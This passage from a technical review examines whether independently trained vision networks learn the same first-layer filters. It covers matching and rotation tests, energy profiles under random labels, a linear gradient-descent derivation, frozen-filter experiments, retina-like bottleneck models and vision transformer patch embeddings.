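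Correlation can also miss real agreement. Two Gabor filters that differ only by a quarter-cycle shift of their stripes are almost uncorrelated. A filter and its negative have the same span, but a search for the highest correlation won't match them. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) addresses another possibility, that two networks represent the same features but spread them over their units differently.

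### Predicting one filter from several

Li and colleagues also tested whether a few units in Net1 could together predict a unit in Net2. For each Net2 response yⱼ they fitted a weighted sum of the Net1 responses xᵢ by minimising

Σⱼ (yⱼ − Σᵢ wⱼᵢxᵢ)² + λ Σ |wⱼᵢ|,

averaged over images. The second term is the absolute-value penalty used in sparse coding, but here it limits the number of units that contribute to each prediction. With the strongest penalty, the average error was about 0.5 in every layer.

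In the first layer, the prediction error was 0.170 without a penalty and 0.172 with a moderate one. A somewhat stronger penalty reduced the average number of Net1 units per prediction to 4.7 and raised the error to 0.235. Predictions in the second layer used fewer units, 2.5 on average, but the error was 0.392. In the third, fourth and fifth layers, the error was between 0.434 and 0.484 even without a penalty, so the mapping predicted very little. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the networks really differed in those layers or the fitting had failed.

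Li and colleagues also clustered the units of both networks together, with similar results. One first-layer cluster contained 135-degree edge filters from both networks, while others contained 45-degree edge filters or colour blobs. They concluded that the networks learn the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors within them. This is close to Altair's guess about the bottom of the hierarchy.

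The numbers support this only roughly, since about a third of the first-layer error remained even when every Net1 unit could contribute. Some of that error comes from the test itself, because Li and colleagues fitted the mapping after the networks had set negative responses to zero, and a weighted sum generally can't undo a rotation after that step. The remaining error therefore probably overstates the difference between the two spans.

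### The same kinds of filter in different proportions

Filters for coarse patterns had much higher average responses than filters for fine ones in all four networks, as expected from the power spectrum of natural images. But the most active individual filters differed between networks. The most active edge filter was horizontal in Net1 and Net4 and vertical in Net2 and Net3. The two most active filters in Net1 responded to uniform patches of black or light blue, but none of the eight most active in Net2 or Net3 did. Li and colleagues found this surprising because anything in the photographs that favoured such filters in one network should have favoured them in the others.

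Net2 may still have had a horizontal edge filter with weaker responses, which the next layer could largely offset with larger weights. But the photographs evidently did not determine which orientation would have the strongest responses. Correlation cannot detect this difference because it ignores the strength of responses.

*Convergent Learning* describes a shared core of features and some rare ones that only one network learns. *Non-uniqueness Phenomenon of Object Representation in Modeling IT Cortex* cites the same experiments as evidence that the four networks' representations are largely different, and increasingly so in deeper layers. That description fits the fourth layer, where 92% of units had no good match, but not the first.

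For the first layer, the disagreement is partly about what should count as convergence. Having the same kinds of filter is too weak a standard, because a layer of fine vertical stripes and a layer of coarse horizontal ones both consist of Gabor filters but pass on different information. Requiring identical filters is too strict, because orientation varies continuously and a layer can only sample it. If one network had filters every 30 degrees starting at 0, and another had them every 30 degrees starting at 15, they would cover the same range without sharing a filter. A fairer test would compare the layers' distributions of orientations, widths and colours, or their energy profiles, which are the filters' average responses to each principal component of image patches.

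The filters' exact shapes also seem to matter little for the task. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2019) reports that Alekseev and Bobe replaced AlexNet's first filters with Gabor filters and still reached its standard accuracy on ImageNet.

### What later comparisons changed

Later work has mostly confirmed that early layers agree best, but has revised the conclusion about basis vectors. In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) randomly rotated the first-layer filters of a trained AlexNet. Hardly any recognisable edge filters remained, even though the rotation left the filters' span unchanged. The paper also criticises semi-matching because a layer with many units can contain a good match for almost anything. Its alternative distributes matches so that every unit in both networks counts equally.

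With this measure, Khosla and Williams compared pairs of image classifiers while gradually rotating the responses of one. The match got steadily worse with rotation, both for networks that differed only in their seeds and for networks with different architectures or training datasets. Rotation would have made no difference if the choice of basis were arbitrary, so individual units recur more than they would if the networks shared only the span of their responses.

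Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, repeated the rotation test on four larger convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. In VGG19, the highest one-to-one score for any layer was 0.80, compared with 0.56 after rotation. In ResNet50, the figures were 0.79 and 0.74. Much of a high score can therefore come from similarities that do not involve individual units. Li and colleagues did not use this control, though Gurnee and colleagues later used a similar one for language models.

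The likely reason why units line up is the step that sets negative responses to zero. If responses can take any non-negative values, the only rotations or reflections that keep them all non-negative are those that merely reorder the units. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove a more general result. Each unit's response has a kink at the point where it rises above zero, and an invertible linear map cannot remove it. If two networks agree up to a linear map in two successive layers, their kinks must therefore fall in the same places, and the units must match individually apart from their scale. This holds only for units whose kinks affect the next layer. The share of units that match is at least

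m / d,

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of such units with which a network of that design can do the task. If a 96-unit layer needed at least 60, for example, at least 62.5% would match. On this account, two networks cannot have exactly the same subspaces and different basis vectors if their next layers also agree and every unit is in use. Li and colleagues' networks do not meet these conditions exactly, since even their second layers mapped onto each other poorly.

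How much agreement researchers find in deeper layers depends strongly on the measure. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, changed only the starting weights and found substantial differences in middle and higher layers. Yet *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* reports that their consistency score for AlexNet's third layer was above 0.95. Li and colleagues had found no good partner for 63% of units in that layer. These results are compatible because networks can agree about which images are similar without having matching units. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) also cites 2021 work in which a single linear layer with an offset closely matched the inner layers of networks trained from different starting weights.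 Li and colleagues may therefore have failed to map the deeper layers partly because their mappings were poorly fitted.

High agreement between first layers is also limited evidence that training runs learn the same filters. *Visual perception of liquids* compared 100 networks that differed in starting weights and the order of training data. Their first-layer similarity was only marginally below 1.0, but the measure ignores rotations. Kapoor and colleagues found that the earliest layers of untrained networks already agree well on such measures, because they compute nearly linear functions of the same pixels. Training changed this agreement little and sometimes reduced it.

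The results also depend on architecture. Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information across the patches, showed no shared axes in Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test. But the test used a summary vector at each layer, so it does not show whether the filters applied directly to the pixels recur. The survey reports that convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in their early layers and become more alike in later ones, the opposite of what one would expect if low-level features were the most objective.

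Kapoor and colleagues also tracked agreement during training and found that nearly all of it appeared within the first epoch, or pass through the training images, long before accuracy peaked. They concluded that the agreement comes more from image statistics and architecture than from the final solution to the task. But one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million labelled photographs, so the labels could still have contributed. Training on the same photographs with different labels would test this more directly.

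## First layers trained on true and random labels

In an extreme version of this test, Chowers and Weiss trained networks on photographs whose classes were picked at random, so that a frog might be labelled a truck. A large network can still learn such labels, but only by memorising them, because nothing in a photograph indicates its label. If early filters form because they help to recognise objects, random labels should produce different filters.

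The networks were image classifiers of two common designs, VGG and ResNet. VGG is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet adds shortcuts around groups of layers. Many of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes.

### The energy profile

Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly a whole layer responds to each pattern in a fixed set, the principal components of image patches, instead of matching filters one to one. Patches vary most along the first component. Each later component is the pattern along which they vary most, out of all patterns at right angles to the earlier components. In photographs, the early components are mostly smooth changes in brightness and the late ones mostly fine detail. A patch of 3×3 pixels with three colours has 27 components.

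Write wₖ for the filters in a layer, K for their number and uᵢ for the i-th component, scaled to length 1. The layer's energy profile is the list of values

eᵢ = √( (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)² ).

For example, suppose two of the components of a 2×2 patch are a vertical edge and a horizontal edge. The vertical and horizontal filters, A1 and A2, respond to the vertical edge with 2 and 0, so its energy is √((4 + 0)/2) = 1.41. The diagonal filters, B1 and B2, respond to it with 1.41 and −1.41, so its energy is again √((2 + 2)/2) = 1.41. The horizontal edge also has the same energy for both pairs, so their profiles are identical even though they share no filters.

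The profile does not depend on the order of the filters, their signs or any rotation that mixes them. Chowers and Weiss compared profiles by correlation, which is also unaffected by overall scale. These differences are harmless, but the profile leaves out other information too. The product WᵀW, which gives a layer's combined sensitivity to every possible pattern, has 378 separate entries for a patch of 27 numbers, and the profile contains only 27 of them.

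| Profiles compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same network, different seeds | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| VGG and ResNet | 0.80 to 0.92 |
| True labels and random labels | 0.90 to 0.96 |
| Trained weights and starting weights | About 0 |

Random labels changed the profile very little, apparently less than a change of architecture did. So, at least for the profile, the labels don't have to contain any information about objects, which largely answers the question that Kapoor and colleagues' first-epoch result left open.

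The near-zero correlation with the starting weights is unsurprising, because random weights favour no pattern over any other, and their almost flat profile would correlate with hardly anything. But the result does rule out some researchers' suggestion that networks trained on random labels have similar first layers because those layers barely move from their starting weights. If that were so, the trained profiles would also be nearly flat.

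### One curve left to explain

A symmetry argument accounts for part of the agreement. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) considered Gaussian inputs and starting weights that favour no direction. Reversing the sign of one principal component changes neither the distribution of inputs nor the distribution of starting weights. Since the labels are random, the reversed training set is as likely as the original. Gradient descent on the reversed set, from reversed starting weights, ends with reversed weights. A filter with components (a, b) along two principal components is therefore as likely as one with components (−a, b), and the product ab averages zero.

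This means the weights vary along the same principal directions as the data. The result holds for any learning rate, any number of classes and any arrangement of later layers. It leaves open only how much weight the filters put on each component.

The argument assumes Gaussian data, which photographs are not, and strictly concerns averages over many training runs. To check it, Maennel and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and found that its filters stayed closely aligned with the principal components of the patches throughout training, with both real and random labels. They suggest that the alignment also occurs with real labels because a 3×3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the label. For example, a few blue pixels could appear in a photograph of a plane, a bird or a boat.

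They then plotted the weight on each component against the standard deviation of the patches along it. In all their experiments the curve rose and then fell, or did only one of the two. They explained the rise by faster learning along components that vary more, and the fall by a correction during training that keeps these components from dominating. They gave no formal argument for this explanation and left the exact shape of the curve as an open question.

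### What gradient descent does to a linear network

Chowers and Weiss derived the curve for a simplified case, a two-layer convolutional network that doesn't set negative responses to zero. The network applies its filters at every position, averages each filter's responses over the image and adds up the averages. Since every step is linear, the output depends only on the image's average patch and the average filter. Each filter therefore gets the same correction at each training step, so tracking the average filter is enough.

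Let a(t) be the average filter's component along one principal component after t steps, starting from zero. Let λ be the standard deviation of the patches along that component, η the learning rate and b the covariance between the component and the label in the training set. Leaving out constant factors, each step of gradient descent on the squared error gives

a(t) = a(t−1) + η(b − λ²a(t−1)), and therefore a(t) = (b/λ²) · (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ).

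Each step closes a fraction ηλ² of the remaining gap between a and its final value, b/λ². The network therefore learns high-variance components first.

If labels and patches are unrelated, b would be zero in an infinite training set. In a finite one, some chance covariance remains, and its typical size is proportional to λ. Substituting this for b gives the predicted profile:

e ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλ²)ᵗ) / λ.

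In this theory, the first layer learns whatever accidental relations exist between the patches and the labels, and the size of these relations depends on the variance of the patches.

As t grows, the profile approaches 1/λ, so the layer's responses to all components have the same variance. This is whitening, which Atick and Redlich proposed the retina does to reduce redundancy, but the network's training objective does not include reducing redundancy.

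The theorem requires that different patches of an image be uncorrelated, which is false for photographs, where neighbouring patches overlap. It also requires small starting weights, labels that are uncorrelated with each single component, and a very large number of patches. The proof treats the size of b as close to its average once there are enough patches. This step is weak for a single output, because the scatter around the average shrinks at the same rate as the average itself and stays about three-quarters as large. The formula therefore describes many classes or training runs together more reliably than it describes a single output.

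The linear network also can't explain why a layer has different kinds of filter, because training adds the same pattern to every filter. A layer with vertical filters, horizontal filters and colour blobs requires the nonlinear step that the theorem leaves out.

### The peak depends on when training stops

Take a learning rate of 0.005 and three components with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. The formula gives these energies:

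| Steps | λ = 10 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 9.93 |
| Limit | 0.10 | 1 | 10 |

After 10 steps, the layer responds most strongly to the component with the highest variance. After 1,000 steps it responds most strongly to the middle component, and eventually to the component with the lowest variance. A researcher who looked only after 1,000 steps might conclude that the network is generally most sensitive to patterns of medium fineness, but the result would have been different earlier or later.

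For small learning rates, the formula peaks at a standard deviation of λ ≈ 1.12/√(ηt), so training for four times as many steps halves the standard deviation at the peak. In natural images, the standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/f, where f is spatial frequency, so the peak moves to stripes half as wide.

The retina's sensitivity curve has a similar peak, but the two curves fall at high frequencies for different reasons. Photon noise causes the fall in the retina, while the linear network's fall begins at frequencies where gradient descent has not yet converged.

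### How well the formula fits real networks

To fit the formula to ordinary nonlinear networks, Chowers and Weiss set one learning rate for all datasets and searched for the number of steps that matched each network best. The average correlation was 0.94 for VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for those trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. When they trained on only two classes at a time, such as dogs and cats, it was between 0.91 and 0.96. Five different networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.90. For random starting weights, it was about 0.1.

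The researchers chose the number of steps in the formula to fit each network's profile, rather than predicting the profile from the known length of training. Changing this number moves the curve's peak, and some value gives a good match for each network. The formula could fit many smooth curves that rise and fall in this way, so the high correlations alone are only moderate support for the explanation behind it.

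Two further experiments support the formula better because they change one of the quantities in it. In the first, Chowers and Weiss stretched the CIFAR-10 patches along one principal component by a constant factor, which changed that component's variance without creating any new relation between patches and labels. Networks trained with true and random labels still had similar profiles, and the formula still fitted them once it included the new variance.

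In the second, they created labels that were predictable from patches. They sorted the images by average energy along one component and divided them into ten equal classes, repeating this for each of the 27 components. When the classes depended on the fifteenth component, the correlation between the profiles for these labels and for random labels fell to around zero. The drop was larger for components that networks trained on random labels tend to use little. Labels can therefore shape the first layer when they depend on low-level patterns, but ordinary object classes apparently depend too little on any single pattern to do so.

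### Edges and full-width waves

An edge detector can have the same energy profile as some other filters that respond to the same frequencies. Like the power spectrum, the profile measures how strong the waves in a filter are but loses much of the information about how they line up.

*Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) measured the excess kurtosis of first-layer responses in three image classifiers during training on ImageNet. It started near zero, the value for a Gaussian distribution, and rose sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. In AlexNet, rough Gabor filters first appeared during the same period and sharpened over the rest of training. The timing suggests that Gabor filters depend on structure beyond variances and correlations, but does not prove it.

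*A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (Torralba and Weiss, 2026) shows that a network can whiten its input without learning edge filters. The paper studies contrastive learning, which uses no labels. A program alters each image, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give similar outputs for two versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. The network in the study had a single convolutional layer of 256 filters, each 11 by 11 pixels, and averaged each filter's responses over the image.

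When the alterations were simple, such as shifted crops of equal size, the filters became sinusoids, which are regular stripes across the whole filter. This happened with three collections of photographs and six sets of artificial images made of fractal noise or overlapping random shapes. The layer whitened its input over a limited range of frequencies, as in the older experiments, but had no localised edge detectors. These appeared only with the stronger alterations common in practice, which vary the size and shape of the crops and distort the colours. Torralba and Weiss suggest that localised filters are better at giving the same response to both versions of an image.

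For the simple alterations, they proved that many different sets of frequencies are equally good solutions. The set the network learned depended on how long it trained, and longer training produced finer stripes. The peak in the linear classifier moves in the same direction, though the two networks have different training objectives. On CIFAR-10, the network was most useful for recognising objects around the hundredth pass through the data, then became less useful even as it kept improving at its training task.

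### Networks that never train their first layer

Chowers and Weiss tested whether classifiers need the learned profile by freezing the first layer of VGG networks at its random starting weights and training only the later layers on CIFAR-10. Freezing the layer reduced accuracy less in deeper networks, and the deepest were almost as accurate as with a trained first layer. The task therefore does not require the learned profile, even though the profile recurs across networks.

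This is probably largely because a VGG network usually has 64 first-layer filters for patches of only 27 numbers. Even if half of the responses to a patch are negative and become zero, enough usually remain to reconstruct the patch. The frozen layer therefore scrambles the image but loses little information, and later layers can undo the scrambling.

Gavrikov and Keuper (2023), in *The Power of Linear Combinations*, tested a more drastic version by freezing every filter that covers more than one pixel, in all layers. On ImageNet, most networks lost between 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35. The networks that did well have additional layers that form weighted sums of the frozen filters' outputs at each position. A weighted sum of filter outputs equals the output of a new filter, so these networks can build many useful filters from random ones, though the operations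 in between can interfere. When Gavrikov and Keuper added enough such sums to a variant of ResNet-18, the frozen version reached 72.5%, compared with 72.6% for the ordinary trained network. Good performance with frozen filters therefore doesn't show that a network can do without learned filters, because it may have learned them as combinations of the frozen ones.

Larger filters are harder to replace with random ones. Gavrikov and Keuper found that freezing filters at random weights reduced accuracy more as filter size grew from 3×3 to 9×9 pixels. Trained large filters vary mostly near their centres, whereas random filters and their sums vary equally everywhere. AlexNet's first filters are larger still. In *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019) froze its first two layers at random weights and trained the rest on ImageNet, and accuracy fell from 59.4%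 to 42.6%. AlexNet's first layer can keep at most 96 of a patch's 363 dimensions, so it matters much more which ones it keeps.

A feature may help a network learn faster even if the network can do without it. Maennel and colleagues trained a small network on random labels and then trained it again on new images. It learned these faster than a fresh network did, even after they scaled the weights back to their original size. The advantage was almost as large when they replaced the trained first-layer filters with random ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. These random filters had the same average energy on each component but none of the individual shapes that training had produced.

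They could also skip the training on random labels and calculate suitable starting filters from the images alone. In a network with three convolutional layers, using calculated filters in the first layer raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 steps from 53% to 55%, and using them in all three layers raised it to 56%. *Pre-Warm* (2026) reports a similar benefit when the first layer starts with the principal components of patches from the first batch of images. Copying raw patches into the filters did not help on any of the colour datasets, so the benefit came from the principal components rather than from image content as such.

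### Early filters from a single photograph

If the first layer depends mainly on simple statistics of patches, a small number of images should be enough to train it. Asano and colleagues used a single picture. They cut more than a million pieces out of it, changing their size, angle and colours, and trained AlexNet on these instead of the 1.28 million photographs of ImageNet. They used three training methods that need no human labels. One of these rotates each image and trains the network to predict the rotation.

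To measure what each layer had learned, they used a probe, a simple classifier that tries to name the ImageNet category from that layer's outputs alone. The figures are percentages of test images that the probe classified correctly:

| How AlexNet was trained | First layer | Fifth layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 million images with labels | 19.3 | 50.5 |
| 1.28 million images without labels | 17.7 to 18.8 | 28.0 to 36.5 |
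| One image without labels | 17.8 to 20.7 | 16.0 to 23.5 |
| Not at all (random weights) | 11.6 | 14.1 |

Training on a single picture gave a first layer as good as training on all of ImageNet, with or without labels, but a far worse fifth layer. The first-layer filters included the familiar Gabor-like edge detectors and blobs of colour. One of the pictures was a drawing of only 600×225 pixels, although it gave less crisp filters than a photograph did with two of the three methods.

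One method's first layer had many edge detectors and another's had many rather repetitive spots, yet the two layers were about equally useful to the probe. Asano and colleagues concluded that a filter's appearance is a poor predictor of its performance, although layers without clear edge detectors did somewhat worse.

The alterations were also essential. In a smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, the probe scored 57.8% on a random first layer and 57.9% on one trained with unaltered copies of one image. Varying the copies' size alone raised this to 67.9%, slightly above the 66.5% for a network trained with labels on the full dataset. The network therefore relied partly on the researchers' own knowledge that natural scenes contain similar patterns at many sizes and angles, which they supplied by rescaling and rotating the picture.

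### Images, labels and gradient descent

The principal components and their variances come from the images, and changing the images changes the filters. Researchers have done this by stretching patches along one component and by training networks on images unlike any photograph. *Pre-training without Natural Images* (2021) describes a ResNet-50 trained to classify computer-generated fractals. Its first-layer filters were visibly different from those of the same network trained on ImageNet or on photographs of places, which suggests that the architecture and gradient descent don't determine the filters by themselves.

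Object labels seem to contribute little to first-layer filters, but the training signal matters in some settings. *Mechanism of feature learning in convolutional neural networks* (2023) proposes that the covariance of a layer's filters is proportional to a measure of which changes to a patch alter the network's output most, and reports high correlations between the two in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. On this account, the function the network learns helps to determine its filters, as it clearly did when patch energy determined the labels. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a less artificial example, a ResNet-34 trained only to reproduce another network's output probabilities. Its first-layer filters were unusually smooth, with a correlation of 0.75 between their colour channels. When training also included ordinary labels, the correlation was 0.54, close to that of a normally trained network.

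In the linear case, a program that solved for the best weights directly would reach the 1/λ profile at once, with no intermediate peak. Gradient descent approaches the same profile but learns the components in order of variance, and the learning rate and number of steps determine how close the layer gets to whitening. The photographs are therefore enough to predict which components a first layer will distinguish and in what order, but not the profile of a particular trained network. Even the complete profile would not show whether the layer has edge detectors or full-width stripes.

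## Retina-like and cortex-like filters from the same images

The retina and V1 process the same scenes, but ganglion cells typically have round filters and simple cells mostly have striped ones. Whitening permits both shapes, so efficient-coding accounts need a further assumption to predict where each will appear. Lindsey, Ocko and colleagues (2019) looked to anatomy for this assumption in *A Unified Theory of Early Visual Representations from Retina to Cortex*. The optic nerve has far fewer fibres than the eye has receptors, and the signals it carries then spread out over a much larger number of cortical cells.

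### A classifier with a narrow layer

Their model is an image classifier with a retinal part and a cortical part. The retinal part has two convolutional layers. The first has 32 channels, where a channel is the output of one filter at every position. The second represents the optic nerve and has 1, 2, 4 or 32. The cortical part has up to four convolutional layers of 32 channels each, followed by two layers that combine signals from the whole image to assign it to one of ten classes. All convolutional filters are 9×9, and every layer except the last sets negative outputs to zero. Lindsey and colleagues trained ten networks of each design on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, rewarding only correct classification.

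A unit in the second layer combines the outputs of many first-layer filters, so its receptive field can't be read directly from its weights. To map it, the researchers calculated how the unit's response changes when each pixel of a blank image changes slightly. Physiologists get an equivalent map by showing an animal faint random noise and averaging the images that precede each spike.

When the second layer had 32 channels, and therefore no bottleneck, most of its receptive fields were oriented. When it had only 4, 2 or 1 channels, its receptive fields were centre-surround, and oriented ones appeared in the next layer, the first of the cortical part.

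To check this impression, Lindsey and colleagues showed each receptive field bars at every orientation. They divided its strongest response at the preferred orientation by its strongest response at right angles to it. A perfectly round field scores 1. These are the averages for networks with one channel in the bottleneck and two cortical layers:

| Receptive fields | Preferred ÷ perpendicular |
|---|---|
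| Retinal output | 1.56 |
| Random noise, for comparison | 1.97 |
| First cortical layer | 3.05 |
| Second cortical layer | 2.57 |

Noise scores well above 1 because any irregular pattern happens to favour some orientation. The retinal fields were significantly rounder than that.

The result held under several changes to the model. In one version, the researchers gave every unit at the retinal output its own weights instead of sharing one filter across all positions. The fields were still round and fell into two groups resembling the retina's on-centre and off-centre cells. The result therefore depends on the number of units in the narrow layer, not the number of different filters. The exception was a network with no cortical convolutional layers, whose retinal fields varied from run to run and were hard to interpret.

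### Why the fields become round

Lindsey and colleagues describe centre-surround fields as the way the network tends to pass information through a narrow layer. If that layer has a single channel, a filter for vertical edges would give zero on horizontal stripes, and no later layer could recover them. A round filter responds to every orientation, so a later layer can still build a vertical edge detector by giving positive weights to one column of round units and negative weights to the column beside it. Oriented units in the model's first cortical layer typically drew on rows of round units in this way, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for the cortex.

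Oriented fields need a layer wide enough to hold many of them. When the researchers put two narrow layers in a row, to imitate the relay between the eye and V1, both layers developed round fields. Oriented fields appeared only in the wide layer that followed.

This explanation is weaker for two or four channels, as a short calculation shows. Write K for a filter's sensitivity to stripes of spatial frequency f that vary in direction θ. To whiten photographs, whose power falls as roughly 1/f², a single filter needs K proportional to f in every direction. An idealised vertical-edge filter has K = f cos θ, which is zero for horizontal stripes, so it cannot whiten by itself. But a horizontal-edge filter has K = f sin θ, and together the two give a total output power of

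(f² cos²θ + f² sin²θ) × 1/f² = 1

at every frequency and orientation. Two oriented channels could therefore have kept all orientations, with the same flat total power as a round filter. The networks learned round fields anyway.

The narrow layer has at least as many outputs as the image has pixels, since one channel produces one number per pixel and four channels produce four. It is narrow only compared with the 32-channel layers on either side, so the model captures the widening from optic nerve to cortex better than the compression from receptors to optic nerve.

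With one channel, the architecture mostly rules out the oriented solution, so the networks with two or four channels are better evidence that architecture selects among solutions the data allow. Both filter shapes were available to them, and the images, labels and training method were the same as in the 32-channel networks. The solutions were not equally good, however, because accuracy rose with the number of channels. The narrow networks found a good solution under a constraint that made the task harder. The data therefore don't fix the shape of the filters in a given layer. The oriented fields are more robust, since they formed in both wide and narrow networks, though in different layers.

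A rival explanation is that noise produces the round fields. Karklin and Simoncelli reported in 2011 that an efficient code for noisy images, with a penalty on firing, has round fields, and that oriented ones appear without the noise. Lindsey and colleagues added noise and a penalty on activity to their network without a bottleneck, but its fields stayed oriented at every setting where it could still do the task. Their network differs from the earlier model in many ways, so this result does not refute the noise explanation, but it does suggest that more than one constraint can produce round fields.

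All these networks learned from the same photographs, so it is unclear how much the images contributed, and Linsker's model produced both kinds of cell without any images. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) provides a partial control, using the same architecture trained on colour images. With a one-channel bottleneck, nearly all units at the retinal output were colour-opponent, meaning that some hues excited them and others inhibited them. The opposed hues were most often red and green. Randomly shuffling the colour channels of the input eliminated colour opponency but not opponent responses to greyscale gratings. Colour opponency therefore depends on the colours in the data as well as on the bottleneck.

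Harris and colleagues also trained networks on the photographs converted to CIELAB, a colour system with one axis for lightness and two for colour. At each layer, these networks had almost the same share of units opponent in both colour and space as networks trained on the ordinary red, green and blue values, so the choice of colour coordinates made little difference to this share.

### The effect of the layers that come after

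The cortical part also influences what the retinal part learns, because training adjusts them together. Lindsey and colleagues measured how linear the retinal output was by predicting each unit's response from a weighted sum of the pixels. The predictions improved as they added cortical layers, and with one bottleneck channel and four cortical layers, the weighted sum accounted for about 90% of the variance. With 32 bottleneck channels, however, linearity peaked at one cortical layer and then declined.

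They explain this as a trade-off. A network with few later layers has to start separating the classes in its retinal part, which takes nonlinear processing and discards information. A deeper network can separate them later and pass the image on nearly intact. Two measurements are consistent with this account. In networks with more cortical layers, a linear decoder reconstructed the original image more accurately from the retinal output, but a linear classifier using the same output was worse at distinguishing the object classes. The trade-off also appeared within single networks, where the more linear of a bottleneck's four channels tended to separate the classes less well.

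A nearly linear retina still helped the later layers. Lindsey and colleagues replaced the retinal part of a deep network with its best linear approximation and retrained the rest. The first cortical layer still separated the classes much better than the first layer of a network without a bottleneck. They attribute this to whitening, mainly because the retinal outputs look whitened.

The same trade-off might explain why retinas differ between species. The most common ganglion cell in the mouse, making up 13% of the total, is a nonlinear detector that probably warns of predators overhead. In primates the most common type is the midget cell, which is close to linear and makes up about half of all ganglion cells and more than 95% of those in the central retina. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that animals with less visual cortex need to extract more features in the eye. They also point out that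 cats and primates have strongly nonlinear ganglion cells too, which makes firm comparisons difficult. Mice and monkeys also use their eyes for different things, whereas every network in the study had the same task. Comparing the species therefore cannot separate the effect of a small cortex from the effect of needing to detect predators overhead.

These studies disagree somewhat about what determines where a feature appears in a network. Lindsey and colleagues found round fields at the bottleneck regardless of how many cortical convolutional layers the network had, as long as it had at least one. Bertoni and colleagues report similar behaviour across networks of different depths, each with a single filter in its first stage. But Harris and colleagues found that the pattern of opponent units moved one layer deeper with every layer they added, and concluded that distance from the output matters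 more than distance from the input. They counted opponent responses and did not measure roundness, which may explain part of the difference.

### Filters too small for stripes

Many current convolutional networks use first-layer filters of only 3×3 pixels. A Gabor filter needs room for its stripes to fade out, and three pixels barely hold one light-dark cycle. At this size, an oriented filter is little more than a brightness difference across the patch:

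| Filter | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, vertical edge | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 | 1, 0, −1 |
| H, horizontal edge | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 |
| V + H, diagonal edge | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0, −1 | 0, −1, −2 |

Mixing V and H in other proportions gives approximate edge filters at every other angle. Two networks with differently oriented 3×3 edge filters may therefore differ only in their choice of basis, which you can't see from pictures of the filters. The energy profile that Chowers and Weiss used avoids this problem. VGG and ResNet had similar profiles, even though neither could have learned a full Gabor pattern in a 3×3 filter.

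Networks with 3×3 filters can still respond to larger stripes in later layers. Each additional 3×3 layer widens the receptive field by two pixels, so without downsampling it takes five layers to cover the 11 pixels of an AlexNet filter. The common claim that first layers learn Gabor filters therefore depends partly on filter size. A centre-surround pattern fits into 3×3 pixels, but Lindsey and colleagues used 9×9 filters throughout, which gave units at the retinal output receptive fields 17 pixels wide.

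### Filters as large as a patch

Vision transformers typically cut an image into separate square patches of 16×16 pixels. In a step called patch embedding, they apply each first-layer filter once per patch rather than sliding it across the image. With three colours, each patch contains 768 numbers, which a standard model turns into 768 outputs.

Researchers describe the learned filters largely from pictures. *Patches Are All You Need?* (2022) reports Gabor-like filters and blobs of colour in ConvMixer, a convolutional network that also begins with patches. Some of its other filters looked like noise, and the paper warns against reading much into them. In *Quick ViTs*, Nordström et al. (2025) note that the filters of two vision transformers, DINOv2 and DeiT III, look qualitatively different. DINOv2 was trained without labels and DeiT III with them, which may explain the difference. For their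 own models, Nordström et al. display principal components of the filters, which show the main patterns in the filters' span rather than individual filters.

Comparing spans would not help here either, because any 768 linearly independent filters span every possible patch, just as any four do for a 2×2 patch. Patch embedding also lacks the step that sets negative responses to zero. In convolutional networks, that step probably helps to line up individual units. There is therefore less reason to expect a transformer to learn stripes rather than mixtures of stripes.

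A vision transformer may not need learned filters in its first layer. Chen, Xie and He (2021), in *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, froze the patch embedding at its random starting weights and trained the rest on ImageNet without labels. This raised a probe's accuracy by 0.4, 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points at three learning rates. Freezing helped because training had been unstable, with sudden jumps in the size of the weight updates that began in the first layer. As Chen and colleagues point out, 768 random filters lose little or nothing that later layers need, but the gain doesn't mean that random filters are better features.

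The result did not carry over to a small model. *A Closer Look at Self-Supervised Lightweight Vision Transformers* (2022) found that ViT-Tiny did better with a learned patch embedding. ViT-Tiny normally has 192 outputs per patch, so it can keep at most a quarter of the 768 dimensions. As with AlexNet, learned filters seem to matter most when the first layer has to discard part of its input.

Researchers have measured low-level features more carefully in the layers after the patch embedding. *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (2026) sorted 900 images into nine groups by simple properties such as the density of edges. In the early layers of three transformers and a convolutional network, more than 48% of an image's nearest neighbors in the model's representation came from its own group. Chance would give about 11% if the groups did not overlap. In the late layers,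 only two of the transformers, DINOv2 and iGPT, remained strongly sensitive to these properties.

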